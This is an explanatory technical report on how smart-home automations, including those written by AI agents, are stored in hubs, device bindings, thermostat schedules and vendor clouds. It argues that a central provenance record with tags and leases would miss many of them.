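# Automations stored on devices, hubs and vendor clouds that a central provenance record misses

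## What does a central record of automations do, and which rules fall outside it?

A smart home contains devices, such as lamps, locks, heating, plugs and sensors, with small computers and radios that let a phone or another machine read and control them. Some devices join the home's Wi-Fi and connect to their manufacturer over the internet. Others save power by using low-energy radio standards such as Zigbee and Z-Wave, and these need a hub, which is a controller, usually a small box near the router, that connects devices to one another and to the internet and runs automations for them. Examples include Samsung's SmartThings box and Home Assistant, open-source software that people install on their own small computer. Many devices also depend on a vendor cloud, which consists of servers owned by the manufacturer or the platform that can store automations and command the device from anywhere.

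An automation, or rule, is a stored instruction that makes a device act later without a person asking, either at a set time or when something happens. *Discovering and Understanding the Security Hazards in the Interactions between IoT Devices* (Zhou, Jia and colleagues, 2018) describes a rule that turns on the air conditioner when the room gets warmer than 70°F. The thermometer reports its reading to a program in the vendor cloud, and that program sends the command. The machine that stores a rule and carries it out is the rule's executor. In this example only the cloud holds the rule, so the cloud is the executor, but nobody can tell that by looking at the air conditioner.

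A central record is the hub's list of automations. The idea examined here is to add a provenance tag and a lease to every entry. The tag records who or what created the automation, when, and at whose request. The lease sets a time limit after which the automation should stop unless someone renews it. An entry might read: "Hall light on when the sensor detects movement at night; created on 9 January by the household's AI agent at the owner's request; lease ends 23 January." Someone who wonders why the hall light keeps coming on could look up this entry.

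A central record of automations works if changing an entry changes the rule. Often the entry only describes a rule stored on another machine, and then the two can stop matching.

### Why automations made by an AI agent call for a record

An AI agent is a system, usually built on a language model, that operates other software on a person's behalf. Someone who asks an agent to turn off a lamp sees the result right away, but an automation stays in place after the conversation ends and may first act the following night or the next winter. By then the person who asked for it may have moved out, and the only record of why the rule exists, if there is one, is in a chat log.

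People also forget rules they write by hand, but a rule written by an agent contains more details that its owner never thought about. "Save energy while I'm away" is one of the requests Google suggests to users of its automation writer. It doesn't specify which devices to control, which temperatures to set, or what counts as being away, so the software fills in those details. Someone who reads the rule a year later sees temperatures and times but can't infer the original request from them. A tag that stores the request with the rule would fix this with little effort.

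The people a rule affects are also often not the people who asked for it. Google lets only household members with admin or settings permission create and manage automations, but those automations can affect every device and everyone in the home, including guests and children who haven't been told why a device behaves as it does.

Agents also make mistakes. Engadget's *Amazon Prime comes with an Alexa upgrade you should know about* describes an assistant whose work users have to double-check. When Google opened its platform to outside agents, it warned that connecting one could lead to "unexpected or even undesired behavior", as quoted in Digital Trends' *Your Google Home can now take orders from Claude*. Users usually notice a wrong one-off command at once, but a wrong rule may go unnoticed until something triggers it.

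### What assistants can create in 2026, and where the rule ends up

Google's home assistant, Gemini for Home, reached its first users in October 2025. Its Help me create feature turns a typed or spoken description into a draft automation with starters (what sets it off), optional conditions (what else must be true at that moment) and actions. An adult home admin with a paid subscription reads the draft, edits it if needed, and saves it. Sample requests in Google's instructions include lights at 7 a.m. and "Lock all the doors when everyone's away." Google expanded these features from six countries to twenty in March 2026, according to Droid Life.

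Since May 2026, cameras can also trigger automations. Engadget's *Google updates Gemini for Home with AI-powered camera automations* reports that the owner describes an event in ordinary words and chooses which cameras should look for it. One of Google's example triggers is "Raccoon near trash bin". In July the feature was more limited than the launch coverage implied. It required the more expensive subscription and US English, and it worked only in the ordinary automation editor, not in Help me create. The model therefore interprets the trigger, but a person sets up the rest of the rule by hand. Google also warns that the trigger can lag by about a minute and advises against relying on it for security.

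The larger change for provenance came with Home MCP, which Google introduced in September 2026. It uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard from Anthropic for connecting AI models to outside tools and data. At launch, an owner could authorize an agent from another company to see the home's rooms and devices, check the devices' state and control them. Tom's Guide's *Google just made a huge smart home move* names Claude among the agents that can connect. An update dated 11 November also let agents view, create and change household automations, including ones that people had made in the app. According to GoogleWatchBlog's *Google Home* (2026), security-relevant actions stay blocked, and an agent can deactivate an automation but cannot delete it.

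When a short visit ends, an agent can switch off a rule it wrote for that visit, if someone asks it to or the agent is still running. Because of the second limit, the inactive rule stays in the list until a person deletes it in the app, and until then anyone with the right permission can reactivate it with a tap. This probably affects few homes for now. Digital Trends describes the launch version as early access for US subscribers on a $20-a-month plan, who also had to set up a Google Cloud project first.

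Google does not say in its instructions where these rules are stored. It does warn that automations can depend on a working internet connection and on the availability of its own services and those of the device makers. This suggests, but does not confirm, that Google's cloud usually runs the rules, and some may run locally.

Alexa+, the version of Amazon's Alexa rebuilt on large language models, also writes automations, which Amazon calls routines. According to Amazon's *About Routines by Voice with Alexa+*, a user can dictate a routine to an Echo speaker, the phone app or a Fire TV, and it can combine several actions, including smart-home control. Amazon says users can do this "without ever opening the app", so a household may acquire a routine that nobody has read. Alexa+ is free with a Prime subscription, which gives it a far wider reach than Home MCP. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, says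 Alexa's backend logic and data storage run on its services. A dictated routine is therefore most likely stored in an Amazon data center, though this too is an inference from the general architecture.

The best evidence on where SmartThings stores automations is a study from 2018. Zhou and colleagues analyzed device software and intercepted network traffic on five platforms, including SmartThings, and they describe automation rules as programs in the cloud, even in homes with a hub. The study predates AI-written routines, and Samsung may have moved some of the work onto the hub since, so it doesn't show what an assistant can create on SmartThings today or where those automations are stored.

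The same study distinguishes Home Assistant as a platform that is not cloud-based. An automation created there is stored on the owner's computer at home. The connector the owner installs determines what an agent can do with it. PolicyLayer, a company that sells a gateway for restricting what agents may do, describes one connector that lets an agent trigger existing automations or switch them on and off, but not write new ones. However, Home Assistant keeps its automations in ordinary configuration files, and an agent with permission to edit those files could add a rule as easily as a person could.

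### Tags and leases are still a proposal

The central record with tags and leases is a design proposal. Google Home has part of a tag but no documented lease.

In the app, each automation is listed with its name, an optional description and whether it is active. Google's instructions for managing automations describe no field for a creator or an end date. For rules made by third-party apps, Google's *Manage third-party app control of smart home devices* points owners to a page that lists them all, and anyone who tries to delete one sees a message naming the app it came from. This message is the closest thing to a provenance tag that Google documents, but it leaves out the person, the date and the request. GoogleWatchBlog and TecnoAndroid's *Google Home si aggiorna* both covered the November update, and neither mentions a label on automations written by an outside agent.

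The description field takes free text, so a careful agent could enter "made for the guest, remove after 23 January" as a makeshift tag. But the note would not end the rule on that date. A lease needs a machine that checks the date and then stops the rule.

Google's documentation doesn't cover Alexa+, SmartThings or Home Assistant, and a smaller manufacturer may have built something closer to the full design. One product that both labels AI-made rules and ends them on a set date would change the conclusion.

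### The four places a rule can live

A rule stored in the hub is the easy case, because the hub both keeps the list and runs the rule, so deleting the entry can delete the rule.

A single device can store an automation in its own memory. Many thermostats hold a timetable, called an on-device schedule, and follow it by their own clock, as do some valves, relays and building controllers. The hub may have sent the timetable, but the thermostat does not need the hub to follow it.

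An automation can also be stored in a link between two devices. For instance, a wall button can store an entry that makes it send commands straight to a particular lamp, without a hub. Such an entry is a direct binding, called an association in Z-Wave. It is still stored in device memory, but neither device contains the whole behavior. The button holds the lamp's address, and the lamp only responds to commands that arrive by radio, so someone who inspects only the lamp may find no trace of the automation.

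The last place is a vendor cloud, where the rule is stored on a company's servers under a user account. The hub may control the same lock or plug as the cloud but have no copy of the cloud's routines.

Copies stored in separate places do become inconsistent in practice. Zhou and colleagues studied how device, phone app and cloud each keep track of the link between a device and its owner's account. On three of their five platforms, including SmartThings, both the device and the cloud store this link, so when the owner removes the device, the cloud has to send an additional command telling it to erase its copy. None of the five platforms strictly kept device, app and cloud in agreement, and the researchers used the mismatches to build working attacks, most of which the vendors later fixed. An account link is not an automation, so the comparison is limited. But a similar problem arises when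 a lease ends in the hub and the rule is stored in a thermostat, because the thermostat needs a message too, and someone must have built the step that sends it.

A rule can run without ever having had an entry in the central record. For example, someone may set a schedule using the buttons on a thermostat, and the hub may never read it. Platforms can also leave rules out on purpose. Oberoi (2026) reports in *Gemini for Home just fixed one of its strangest limitations* that since September 2026 Google Home has respected the visibility settings of third-party automation apps, so a routine that its owner marks as private in such an app no longer appears in Google's list. Oberoi presents this as a way to reduce clutter, and it is, but it also means a complete-looking list can omit working rules.

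An orphaned rule once had an entry in the central record and still runs after the entry, the tag or the lease is gone. Disconnecting a third-party app from Google Home is a likely way to create one. Google warns that disconnecting the app does not delete the automations created through it, and that editing them requires that app. An owner who disconnects an app to get rid of it may therefore keep its rules but lose the usual way to change them.

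The distinction matters for cleanup because an orphaned rule may have left a trace, such as an old log, a backup of the record or the agent's own notes. An unrecorded rule leaves nothing to look up, so whoever is cleaning up has to start by searching the devices and the clouds.

### An example house

In this invented example, a house has a hub that keeps a central record of the proposed kind, with tags and leases. An AI agent can write to the hub, to the devices connected to it, and to the owner's account with the maker of the front-door lock. Google's Home MCP would stop an agent from unlocking a door, but this agent works through the lock maker's own service, which has no such block.

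A guest is coming to stay from 9 to 23 January. The guest room is cold, the hall is dark at night, and the guest will get back from work before anyone else is home. The owner explains this to the agent and asks it to deal with these problems. The agent creates four rules, one in each place.

| Rule | What it does | Where it lives |
|---|---|---|
| Hall light | Turns the light on low when the sensor detects movement between 11 p.m. and 6 a.m. | The hub |
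| Guest-room heating | Raises the room to 21°C at 6:30 a.m. and lowers it to 17°C at 10 p.m. | The thermostat's memory |
| Heater button | Switches the plug of an electric heater on or off when someone presses the bedside button | A direct binding between button and plug |
| Front door | Unlocks the door at 5:30 p.m. on weekdays | The lock maker's cloud |

The agent also adds four entries to the central record. Each has a lease that ends at noon on 23 January and a tag with the agent's name, the date and the owner's request.

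## How can two devices hold a rule between themselves?

In the example house, the guest's heater button rule would be the hardest of the four to find by inspection, because it consists only of a few numbers in the button's memory that determine where a press sends a command.

Zigbee, Z-Wave and Matter each have their own format for such links, and none of the formats has room for a provenance tag or a lease.

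### What a Zigbee binding contains

A Zigbee device has a permanent 64-bit address and a short address that it uses within its current network. Numbered endpoints represent its separate parts, such as the two buttons of a double switch. Each endpoint supports one or more clusters, which are sets of commands and readings for a single function, such as On/Off or brightness.

A binding connects one endpoint and one cluster of a sending device to a destination. The sending device stores the binding, so a request to bind a switch to a lamp goes to the switch. In an example from *Binding*, a guide by the radio-chip maker Silicon Labs, the lamp sends this request. The lamp is also the network's coordinator, the device that starts the network, which in most homes is the hub. The table below sets out this example using the six fields defined in the *Zigbee Specification* (2023) from the Connectivity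 Standards Alliance, the industry body behind Zigbee and Matter.

| Field | Size | Content in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Source address | 8 bytes | The switch's permanent address, 000B57FFFE492BC7 |
| Source endpoint | 1 byte | The part of the switch that will send the commands |
| Cluster | 2 bytes | On/Off, which has the number 0x0006 |
| Destination mode | 1 byte | One device (the alternative is a group) |
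| Destination address | 8 bytes, or 2 for a group | The lamp's permanent address, 000B57FFFE25F9F4 |
| Destination endpoint | 1 byte, absent for a group | The part of the lamp that will receive the commands |

The fields add up to 21 bytes for a single lamp and 14 for a group. The switch adds an entry to its binding table and replies that it succeeded. If the table is full, or if the switch doesn't support bindings (the standard makes them optional), it replies with an error. Several entries can have the same source, so the table amounts to a mapping:

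(source device, source endpoint, cluster) → {destination 1, destination 2, …}

This leaves no room for conditions, such as the night-time limit on the guest's hall light.

The stored entry also has no field for provenance. Silicon Labs lists eight fields for the entry in its software: its position in the table, its type, the network it belongs to, the two endpoints, the cluster, and the lamp's short and permanent addresses. The entry doesn't keep the address of the device that sent the request. An owner who reads the table later can learn that this button controls that lamp, but not whether an agent, a person or an installer set it up.

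When the destination is a group, the rule is spread over more devices, because the switch stores only a 16-bit group number and each lamp stores its own membership of the group. If someone adds a third lamp to the group, the switch controls that lamp too, although the switch's entry hasn't changed. A central record that copied only that entry would miss the new lamp.

### Who can write one, and how long it stays

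By default, any device on the network may send a bind request. The specification also defines a restricted mode, in which a device accepts bind requests only if they come from the Trust Center and have an extra layer of encryption. The Trust Center, normally the hub, is the device that manages the network's security keys. Manufacturers can add their own check. According to Silicon Labs' *Binding Table*, the product's software can accept a remote request, ignore it or handle it another way.

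In a second Silicon Labs example, the coordinator tells the same switch to control another lamp. The device that requests a binding, the one that stores it and the one being controlled can therefore all be different. A hub can easily record the bindings it requests, but when another device makes the request, the standard doesn't require anyone to notify the hub.

Once the entry exists, it stays in the binding table. The specification requires the table to survive a power failure or a device reset, which here means a restart, not the factory reset described below. Silicon Labs says its stack, the radio software beneath the product's own program, never adds or deletes entries automatically "for any reason" and only updates the lamp's short address when that changes. The entry has no timer that could serve as a lease.

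The link is also one-way, and Silicon Labs notes that the receiving device need not have any information about it. A lamp handles a command from a bound switch like any other valid command.

Most owners create bindings through hub software, where a single instruction can produce several entries. Zigbee2MQTT is an open-source program that connects Zigbee devices to home automation software. When the user names a remote and a bulb, the program by default binds every function it supports, according to Zigbee2MQTT's *Binding*. The sample response lists scenes, on/off and brightness, which become three entries in the remote's memory. If a battery-powered remote is asleep, the request usually fails until someone presses a button to wake it.

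The hub's interface may not show whether the request worked. In *Zigbee association (Binding) in Thingsplex*, the hub maker Futurehome describes its version of the feature as experimental and warns that users get no visual confirmation of success. A central record could therefore also list a binding that the switch never stored.

### One button press with the hub unplugged

Suppose the switch has its entry and someone then unplugs the hub. A press on the switch has the following effects:

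1. The switch's software prepares an On/Off command for the endpoint that belongs to the button.
2. The stack searches the binding table for that endpoint and cluster and finds the lamp's permanent address.
3. To deliver the message, the stack needs the lamp's current short address. If the switch has restarted since the last press, it no longer has this address, so it broadcasts a request for it. The lamp can reply directly.
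4. The command travels to the lamp, either directly or through other mains-powered devices that relay it, and the lamp turns on.

The hub plays no part in this. Zigbee2MQTT lists this as an advantage of bindings, since they work even when the home automation software, Zigbee2MQTT itself or the coordinator is down. A battery-powered switch, however, communicates through a nearby "parent" device. If its parent was the hub and the hub is down, the switch has to find another parent first.

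After the hub comes back, its log has no entry for the press. At best, the hub can detect that the lamp is on. When Zigbee2MQTT creates a binding, it also configures the lamp to report state changes, but lamps differ in what they can report. According to Zigbee2MQTT's compatibility list, IKEA and Innr lamps report on/off, brightness and color, while GLEDOPTO lamps report none of these. The hub may therefore show a lamp as off while it is on. If the lamp does report, the log shows a change without a cause, which an investigator could easily mistake for someone using the lamp by hand.

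### Z-Wave associations

Z-Wave organizes these links by event. A device has numbered association groups, each for something the device can report or command. A controller creates a link by sending the device a group number and the target's ID. Silicon Labs' *Z-Wave Association Basics* gives the example of a temperature sensor with two groups. The sensor uses group 1 to send readings to the hub and group 2 to switch a relay directly when the temperature crosses a threshold.

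Group 1 is called the lifeline. It carries readings, as well as events such as a low battery, tampering or a manual reset. The hub adds itself to this group when the device joins. A program that reads a house's associations will therefore find at least one that isn't an automation on practically every modern device, and it has to filter these out. It can't skip group 1 on every device, because some older ones may still use it for something other than the lifeline, according to a post in *FAQ*, a thread on the SmartThings community forum.

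Groups 2 and higher usually contain the links that command other devices. The Smartest House, in a support guide for Z-Wave owners, gives the example of a leak sensor and a main water valve. The owner enters the valve's ID in the sensor's group 2, and the sensor closes the valve whenever it detects a leak.

A Z-Wave association entry contains less information than a Zigbee binding. A binding includes the cluster, so a reader can at least tell that it concerns, for example, on/off or brightness. An association contains the target's ID and sometimes an endpoint number, and the manufacturer decides what each association group does. "Group 2: device 14" could mean "close the valve" on one sensor and "turn on the fan" on another. Newer devices can supply descriptions of their groups, but first-generation Z-Wave products had them only in the paper manual.

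The commands are mostly fixed. The Smartest House explains that an associated motion sensor sends only "on" when it detects motion, and that a button may need two presses if someone has switched the lamp from an app since the last press. The button alternates between on and off and receives no feedback about the lamp's state.

Both devices must also have joined the network at the same security level. Z-Wave has an unencrypted level, an older encrypted one called S0, and three newer ones under the name S2. The hub assigns the level when a device joins, and some hubs don't let the owner choose a lower one. If a new sensor joined with S2 and an old lamp joined with no security, an association between them won't work. The sensor may still store the entry, so finding one doesn't prove that the rule works.

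When the hub is unplugged, a Z-Wave button press works almost the same way as a Zigbee one. Futurehome's *Z-wave associations/connection* confirms that associations work with the hub switched off. The Smartest House adds that the device first tries several times to reach the missing hub through the lifeline group before it contacts the other groups, so the lamp may respond late.

Devices that joined through Z-Wave Long Range, a mode in which each device communicates directly with the hub, can't use direct associations. According to The Smartest House, owners need a home automation interface to program associations. If so, most Z-Wave links begin as a command from a controller that could have recorded them, unlike some Zigbee links.

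### Matter puts an entry on both devices

Matter is the newest of the three standards, and its Binding cluster replaces Zigbee's binding table. The switch has a list of targets, and each target has up to five fields. matter.js, an open-source implementation of Matter that reproduces passages of the specification, lists them:

| Field | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Node | The device to control |
| Group | A group to control, as an alternative to a single device |
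| Endpoint | The part of the target device, absent if there is a group |
| Cluster | The function to control |
| Fabric index | The administration to which the entry belongs |

Only the fabric index is required in every entry. As in Zigbee, an entry has no author, date or expiry. The matter.js text comes from Matter 1.3, published in May 2024, but Google's *BindingTrait.TargetStruct*, a reference page for app developers, lists the same five fields. The Connectivity Standards Alliance's release highlights mention no change to bindings from then through version 1.6 (June 2026).

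Unlike Zigbee and Z-Wave, Matter also requires an entry on the lamp, because each Matter device checks every incoming command against its own access control list. Nordic Semiconductor's *Access Control Guide* lists four parts of an entry: the privilege level, how the sender proves its identity, which senders the entry covers, and which parts of the device they may use. To turn on a lamp, the switch normally needs the "Operate" privilege. Without it, the lamp refuses the command and replies "access denied". A reply in *studying Matter*, a thread on Nordic's support forum, confirms that each bulb needs an entry that admits the switch.

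This makes Matter links easier to discover. An investigator who finds a switch with the Operate privilege on the lamp's access list has good evidence that someone intended a link, even if the switch is asleep. However, the entry doesn't identify who created it either. It may also be too general to help, because an entry with no listed senders admits every device that proves its identity in the specified way.

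Space limits can make the evidence even less clear. Nordic notes that the standard guarantees room for only three access entries per fabric, with four senders each. One of the three normally belongs to the administrator, so several switches may have to share an entry. Software built on the Matter development kit that Nordic describes must rewrite the whole access list to change a single entry. An agent that adds a switch without copying the existing entries would delete other permissions, possibly including the administrator's.

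Matter bindings may still be rare in ordinary homes. According to an undated article on matter-smarthome, a website about the standard, Amazon, Apple, Google and SmartThings had not included bindings in their systems. Google's developer page shows that its software has a format for them, but this does not mean that Google offers them to users. In the article's example, an Eve temperature sensor controls radiator valves through bindings that the owner sets up in Eve's app. The household's main platform might have no screen that shows these bindings.

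### Several administrators for one switch

A fabric is the set of Matter devices and controllers under one administration. A device can belong to several fabrics at once, and Nordic Semiconductor's *Matter multiple fabrics feature* explains that their administrators can be unrelated and come from different companies. For example, someone might set up a switch with SmartThings and later share it with Google Home. SmartThings has to open the switch for pairing, and afterwards both platforms have administrator rights on it.

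The binding list is "fabric-scoped", which means each entry belongs to one fabric, identified by the fabric index. This index is the closest thing to a provenance tag in any of the three standards. According to matter.js' *FabricDescriptor*, the device also stores a vendor ID and a label for each fabric. An investigator could therefore trace an entry to the Google fabric, for example, but couldn't tell which person or agent used Google's app to create it, or when.

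It is less clear whether one platform can read the bindings that another has written. The fabric-scoped label shows which fabric owns an entry, but neither matter.js's description of the Binding cluster nor Nordic's guides specify whether a second administrator reading the list receives every entry or only its own. A test would need one switch and two controllers, one to write a binding and the other to read the list.

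Even a complete list might be of limited use, because Matter device IDs apply only within one fabric. A lamp can have one ID in the SmartThings fabric and another in Google's, so the second platform could receive an ID it can't match to the lamp. Until someone runs the test on the products concerned, an empty binding list that a hub reads from a shared switch isn't proof that the switch has no bindings. Matter 1.6 introduced an optional shared fabric with a central datastore, which could reduce this problem for platforms that adopt it.

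### Links that people make by hand

Two Zigbee features allow people to link devices without giving the hub a command.

To use Touchlink, someone holds a remote about 10 centimeters from a lamp and starts the process, usually with a button. According to Silicon Labs' *Touchlink Commissioning*, the remote then broadcasts eight scan requests, five on one radio channel and one on each of three others, and waits for a lamp to respond. A remote that already belongs to a network asks the lamp to join it. If both are new, they form their own network without a hub. Zigbee2MQTT's *Touchlink* confirms that this process can bind a remote to a light without involving the coordinator.

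In a home with a hub, the second case creates a rule that the hub can't discover by querying the devices on its network, because neither the remote nor the lamp is on that network. Touchlink can also remove a lamp from the network it is already on, although the lamp's software may refuse. If the lamp is removed, the hub's device list will include a missing lamp, which an owner might notice.

According to Zigbee2MQTT, most Philips and IKEA devices support Touchlink, as do some Tuya bulbs and Namron relays. For security, some devices disable Touchlink a few minutes after they receive power, so a visitor with a remote would first have to switch the lamp off and on again.

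The other feature, finding and binding, works between devices on the same network. One device, the target, enters a mode in which it identifies itself. The other, the initiator, broadcasts a query to find devices in this mode. As Microchip's *Finding and Binding* explains, the initiator then requests a description of each one's functions, compares them with its own, and creates a table entry for every match. The initiator writes these entries into its own memory, so no bind request crosses the network. A hub that monitored the radio traffic for bind requests would miss these links.

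It is unclear how often owners can start this from the device itself. The Connectivity Standards Alliance's *Base Device Behavior XML PICS* (2021), a form that manufacturers fill in for certification, requires simple devices to support finding and binding but makes a way to start it on the device optional. One completed copy, apparently for a door lock, lists support for the feature but no such trigger and no Touchlink. STMicroelectronics' *Zigbee Binding* notes that software can start the process automatically, so some products may not need a trigger, and a device could acquire a binding that nobody specifically requested.

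### When a device leaves the network or someone resets it

An owner who wants to be sure that a link is gone may remove the switch from the network or reset it, but whether a reset works depends on its kind. Texas Instruments' *What's New in Zigbee 3.0* (2019) distinguishes two. A reset to "factory defaults" restores the device's settings but keeps its network, groups and bindings. A reset to "factory new" clears all persistent data except a security counter. An instruction to leave the network permanently also triggers a "factory new" reset, and Microchip's *BDB Reset* likewise requires a device to clear its Zigbee data after it leaves.

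A switch that follows these rules loses its bindings when it leaves the network. If only the lamp leaves, the switch keeps its entry, since Silicon Labs' stack never deletes one automatically. The entry contains the lamp's permanent address, so the old link should work again if the lamp rejoins months later, unless the product's own software has deleted the entry.

In *How to Bind?*, a Home Assistant community forum thread with posts from 2023, one user writes that some devices keep their binding tables even after they leave a network or receive a reset command. The user names no models and describes no test, and may have encountered the milder kind of reset. The post is a reason to check that a device clears its bindings before relying on it to do so, but it doesn't show how common the problem is.

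Another user in the thread posted detailed logs of deleting all eight bindings from an Aqara remote. A read a minute later returned an empty table, but about an hour after that the table had seven entries. All seven pointed to the hub, and some differed from the deleted ones. The entry for the relay that the user wanted to control did not return. The user concluded that everything had come back, but the hub's software or the remote had probably just set up the usual connection between them again. This is therefore weak evidence that deleted links between devices come back.

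The same logs show that a binding table can be an unreliable guide to what a device does. While the table was empty, presses on the remote still reached the hub and triggered an automation there. Later the user gave the remote two new bindings to the relay, and the table listed both, but pressing the button did nothing.

Z-Wave guidance from Futurehome and The Smartest House explains how to create associations but not whether they survive when a device leaves the network. In Matter, a device that leaves one fabric can use the fabric index to identify and remove that fabric's bindings while keeping the rest.

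## How does a schedule inside a thermostat or controller work without the hub?

A direct binding acts only when someone presses a button or a sensor detects something. The guest-room heating rule in the example house needs no such event because the thermostat follows its stored timetable using its own clock.

### Writing a week into a Zigbee thermostat

A hub can change a thermostat's setpoint (its target temperature) according to the hub's own rules, in which case the timetable exists only in the hub. The hub can also send the thermostat a Set Weekly Schedule command that contains a timetable. The thermostat stores this timetable and starts to follow it, which makes the thermostat the executor.

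Early versions of Matter adopted this command from Zigbee, and the Connectivity Standards Alliance's *Matter Application Cluster Specification* (2023) describes each of its fields. A schedule is a list of transitions, each with a time in minutes since midnight and a heating setpoint, a cooling setpoint or both, that apply from then on. Three bytes before the transitions give their number, the days they apply to and the kind of setpoint they contain.

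The exact byte layout appears in dresden-elektronik's *thermostat.cpp*, part of the code of deCONZ, a program that connects Zigbee devices to other home software. In that layout, the guest-room timetable for Monday takes 11 bytes:

| Bytes (hexadecimal) | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 02 | Two transitions follow |
| 02 | Monday (each day has its own bit: Sunday is 01, Monday 02, Tuesday 04 and so on) |
| 01 | Heating setpoints only |
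| 86 01 | 390 minutes after midnight, or 6:30 a.m. |
| 34 08 | 2,100 hundredths of a degree, or 21°C |
| 28 05 | 1,320 minutes after midnight, or 10 p.m. |
| A4 06 | 1,700 hundredths of a degree, or 17°C |

The low byte of each two-byte number comes first, so 86 01 means hexadecimal 0186, or 390 in decimal. The hub can select all seven days at once by replacing the second byte with 7F. Some thermostats accept only one day per command, so the hub has to send them seven commands. The eighth bit of the second byte selects a separate timetable for when the household is away.

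None of the 11 bytes identifies the agent or the owner, and none contains the date 23 January.

One command can carry up to ten transitions, so a longer timetable needs several commands. Two attributes, values that other devices can read, give the number of transitions the thermostat can store per week and per day. Their ID numbers (0x0021 and 0x0022) are the same in Nordic Semiconductor's Zigbee software and the Matter specification. If a timetable doesn't fit, the thermostat reports insufficient space.

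A new schedule command replaces only the days it covers. In an example from the Connectivity Standards Alliance, a thermostat has four setpoints for every day and receives a command with a single setpoint for Saturday. It should replace Saturday's four setpoints with the new one and leave the other six days unchanged. One schedule can therefore come from several sources. An agent may have set Monday to Friday and a previous tenant may have set Saturday, while Sunday may still have its factory settings. A single provenance tag for the whole schedule would then be wrong for part of the week.

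Another attribute (0x0025) switches the scheduler on and off. When its lowest bit is 0, the setpoint changes only if someone adjusts it at the thermostat or remotely. If a hub turns the scheduler off, the timetable stays in memory, and a person at the thermostat can switch the scheduler back on. Zigbee also has a command that clears the timetable, but STMicroelectronics' *Thermostat* lists that command as optional.

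The specification allows a thermostat whose timetable a hub can't edit through these commands. Such a thermostat may still offer the on/off attribute, so a hub could control whether the timetable runs without having a record of what it contains.

### Matter's replacement

Matter has since dropped this format. Its definition file for thermostats (Connectivity Standards Alliance, copyright 2021, with later revisions) now allows the old schedule feature only on Zigbee devices and marks it as deprecated elsewhere. Matter 1.4, released in November 2024, replaced it with a new kind of schedule and with presets, which are saved temperatures for situations such as sleeping, waking or being on vacation. Both features are optional.

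A thermostat can store several schedules and follow one of them at a time. Each entry has these fields:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Handle | An ID that the thermostat generates and never uses again for another schedule |
| System mode | Heat, cool or auto |
| Name | Up to 64 characters, optional |
| Preset | A default preset for the schedule's transitions, optional |
| Transitions | A list in which each item has its days, a minute of the day, and usually a preset or temperatures |
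| Built-in | Marks a schedule that controllers can change but not delete |

As with bindings, the entry has no field for an author, a creation date or an end date. If the thermostat supports names, the name could hold a makeshift tag, as the description field can in Google Home. The handle may be more useful because no newer schedule will have the same one. If a central record stores it, a later check can show whether that particular schedule is still in the thermostat. The check can't show that the schedule is unchanged, because an edited schedule keeps its handle.

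Presets create a problem similar to that of Zigbee groups. Suppose a schedule switches to the "sleep" preset at 10 p.m. and someone raises that preset from 17°C to 20°C. The bedroom is now warmer every night, although the schedule entry hasn't changed.

According to the reference text in matter.js, taken from Matter 1.5.1, the transition in force is normally the latest one that has already passed that day. If none has passed yet, the thermostat uses the last transition from the previous day, or from an earlier day if necessary. A schedule with an entry only for Monday can therefore set the temperature on Thursday.

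A thermostat that supports these schedules must be able to synchronize its clock. The manufacturer decides how it handles the change to and from daylight saving time, so a transition scheduled for 2:30 a.m. might run twice on one night of the year and not at all on another.

In Matter, a controller needs the "Manage" privilege to write a schedule to a thermostat. The lower "Operate" privilege, which a wall switch needs to control a lamp, is enough to change the current setpoint.

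All of this applies only if the manufacturer included the feature. A Matter thermostat without it can still have a schedule in the manufacturer's own format, which the owner may be able to see only in the manufacturer's app.

### Z-Wave timetables

A device that supports Z-Wave's Climate Control Schedule commands can store up to nine switching points for each weekday, each with an hour, a minute and a setback. The setback is a difference from the setpoint, in tenths of a degree, whereas Zigbee and Matter store the temperature itself. With a setpoint of 20°C and a setback of −4 degrees, the device heats to 16°C, but a hub that reads only the setpoint may still show 20°C.

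Z-Wave also has a more general Schedule group, not limited to heating, in which a device stores another Z-Wave command with a start time and a duration. The revision history in the Z-Wave Alliance's *Z-Wave Application Command Class Specification* (2021) dates the fourth version of this group to 2017 and the addition of another group, Generic Schedule, to 2019.

Some Z-Wave thermostats store the timetable in their ordinary configuration settings instead of using schedule commands. In one model, settings 41 to 44 hold four times of day, and settings 45 to 72 hold a temperature for each of the four periods on each day of the week. A hub that displays device settings would show all 32 numbers, but a program that looks only for schedule commands would miss the schedule.

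### Which hubs show these timetables

deCONZ displays a Zigbee timetable as a line of text, such as "Monday,Tuesday 06:00 2100 22:00 1700", and lets the user edit it and switch the scheduler on or off. After it writes a timetable, it asks the thermostat for each day's entries again, one day per second. Even so, its copy can be incomplete. The dresden-elektronik code asks only for heating setpoints and only for the seven weekdays, so it would leave out cooling times and an away timetable.

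A radiator valve sold by Lidl runs its timetable without the hub, but its clock may still depend on the hub for corrections. Zigbee2MQTT's *Lidl 368308_2010* lists a setting for each day of the week. It also lets the user choose whether the program counts seconds from 1970 or from 2000 when the valve requests the time, and suggests trying 2000 if the valve has the wrong weekday. 1970 began on a Thursday and 2000 on a Saturday, so a valve that counts from the wrong year would be two weekdays off and could run Wednesday's timetable on a Monday.

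Home Assistant's standard thermostat control has fields for the mode, target temperature and presets, but no field for a weekly schedule. An add-on or a particular device's connector may supply one.

For Z-Wave, there are a few reports from users. These are anecdotes about individual installations and can't show how most hubs behave:

- In an exchange between Jackson and spy0r on the forum of openHAB, another open-source hub program, a log from April 2016 contains a warning and an error about the same device. Both state that openHAB doesn't support its Climate Control Schedule commands. Jackson mentions having removed other messages about unsupported commands from the software.
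- In *Unsupported command class CLIMATE_CONTROL_SCHEDULE*, a thread on the same forum, one user explains that these commands concern a temperature offset and are normally of no interest, then asks how to keep such messages out of the log.
- In *Danfoss LC13 (aka Popp/Devolo) temperature calibration (set permanent offset)?*, a user who had moved to Home Assistant from another hub program couldn't find a way to set a permanent offset on a radiator valve. The setting depends on the same group of commands.

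In the two openHAB cases, the log message was a clue that the device might be able to hold a timetable, but it was treated as clutter. However, none of these users reports that a forgotten timetable changed the heating, and both programs may handle the commands differently today.

### Two clocks and one setpoint

The hub and the thermostat conflict when each has a schedule for the same room. According to matter.js, when a Matter schedule reaches a transition with a heating temperature, the thermostat copies that temperature into its heating setpoint. A hub changes the same setpoint when it adjusts the heating, and the most recent write takes effect.

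Suppose the hub has a rule to set 20°C at 8 a.m., and the thermostat has an older program that sets 16°C at 9 a.m.:

| Time | Event | Setpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 8:00 | The hub sends 20°C | 20°C |
| 9:00 | The thermostat's own program reaches its next transition | 16°C |
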